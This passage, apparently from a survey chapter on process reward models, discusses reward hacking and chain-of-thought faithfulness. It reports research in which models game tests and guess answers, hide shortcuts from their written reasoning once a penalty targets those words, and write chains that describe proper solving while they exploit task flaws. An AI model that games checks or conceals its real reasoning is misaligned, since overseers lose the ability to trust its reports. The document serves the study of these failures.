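DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, decided against using PRMs to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, whether to score steps or whole solutions, because its researchers had observed models exploiting such scorers during large-scale training. Retraining the scorer also takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the project also rejected PRMs because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

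DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1, was trained with rewards from simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to solve hard problems without step scores, but it doesn't show that the model's steps are sound, because the rules never checked them.

Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. A weakness that shows up in one of every 100,000 solutions would appear about 50 times, and training would reinforce it each time.

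Ren and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the answer encourages the hacking they found, in which a model searches or guesses instead of deriving the answer. Under such a reward, a lucky guess scores as high as a derivation, and guessing is always better than giving up. They have not tested this conjecture by training models with different rewards. If it is right, training needs some reward for the process too.

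### Making step scores usable in training

Step scores have helped in smaller training runs. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues used their PRM to train Mistral-7B, and its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. So training on step scores doesn't always lead to exploitation, though these results don't show what would happen after millions of solutions.

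The most common remedy is to combine the step score with a check that the model can't sway through wording alone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* bases part of its reward on a rule-based check that the judge can't influence. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method that combines step scores with the results of running the code in programming tasks. In the AIME experiment, a check of the final answer would have given the empty sentence no credit for correctness.

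A method called PRIME tackles the cost of retraining. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes its step rewards as "implicit", because it derives them from whether the model's own attempts end in the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier explain the general idea. Researchers train a language model to prefer chains with correct answers to chains with incorrect ones, then compare it with the model they started from:

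step score = log p(step, trained model) - log p(step, initial model)

A step scores well if training made it more probable. Because no one has to label steps, the researchers can keep updating the scorer on new attempts as the model changes. This makes it harder for the model to exploit a fixed weakness in the scorer. But the labels come from answers, so the scores measure how useful a step is for reaching a right answer. A model trained this way may get better at finding right answers without writing more valid steps, just as PRMs trained on continuations are good at choosing answers and bad at finding errors.

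### Penalizing what a model writes

Training can also improve the text of a chain while the behaviour behind it gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses an example Google found in one of its training runs. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the task, accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

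Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 36.4% is the share of shortcuts, not of all solutions, that the model left unmentioned, so it still mentioned most shortcuts. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement when there was none.

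The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Rewarding a model with a step scorer creates a similar incentive, since the model can get the reward by leaving out the step that would score badly.

### Support in the text and the model's actual computation

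A step score measures whether the written steps support the answer, not whether the model used them to produce it. Researchers call the second property *faithfulness*, but the word is ambiguous. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that most papers use it to mean consistency with the problem and the earlier steps, while others use it to mean an accurate account of the model's internal process. ROSCOE's Faithfulness scores measure neither, only similarity to the source.

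Suppose the pens problem comes with a note that the answer in the key is 28. The model copies the 28 and then writes "3 * 12 = 36, and 36 - 8 = 28." Both steps are valid and deserve full marks, but the model didn't use them to get its answer.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' reasoning chains mention what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

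If the hinted answer is wrong, the chain must contain an error that a good step scorer could find, but if the hinted answer is right, every step may be correct and the scorer would have nothing to detect. The experiment covers only cases where a hint changed the answer, and both models date from early 2025, so its percentages don't measure how often models reason unfaithfully in general.

A model can produce misleading chains even when no penalty targets their content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that open models learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. In some runs, the researchers added a KL penalty, a standard term that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Those models still learned to exploit the flaws, but their chains described solving the problem properly. One possible reason is that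 the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so an honest account would have incurred a larger penalty.

Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, asked whether the steps need to be right at all. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using examples that gave a search algorithm's steps followed by the solution. For some models, they replaced the steps in each example with steps from an unrelated maze. These models found correct paths about as often as models trained on the right steps, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Models trained on the right steps also sometimes produced invalid steps but still found a correct path.

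So writing intermediate text can help a model even if the text doesn't describe a valid argument for its answer. It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models, because the maze models were small and their steps were formal records of a search rather than sentences with meanings learned from billions of other texts.

A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs only the text of the proof, because a valid proof is valid however its writer found it. But someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on the next problem, or find out whether it relied on a hint, has to run an experiment. One option is to change a step and have the model continue. If "3 * 12 = 36" becomes "3 * 12 = 40" and the model's answer changes from 28 to 32, it used the step. If the answer is still 28, the model may have ignored the step or corrected it without saying so, which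 means one test isn't conclusive.

### Right answers with faulty steps

Faulty steps can also lead to right answers, and on hard problems this is common. Of the solutions to Omni-MATH problems in *ProcessBench* that end in the right answer, 51.8% contain a faulty step. When faults are this common, a scorer must be very accurate for a passing score to be good evidence that a solution is sound. On *ProcessBench*'s hardest problems, the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM found the faulty step in 56.0% of the faulty solutions with right answers. Suppose a scorer rejects that share of faulty solutions and accepts 90% of sound ones. Given 1,000 solutions with right answers, 518 faulty and 482 sound, it would pass 228 faulty and 434 sound ones, so about a third of the solutions that pass would still contain an error.
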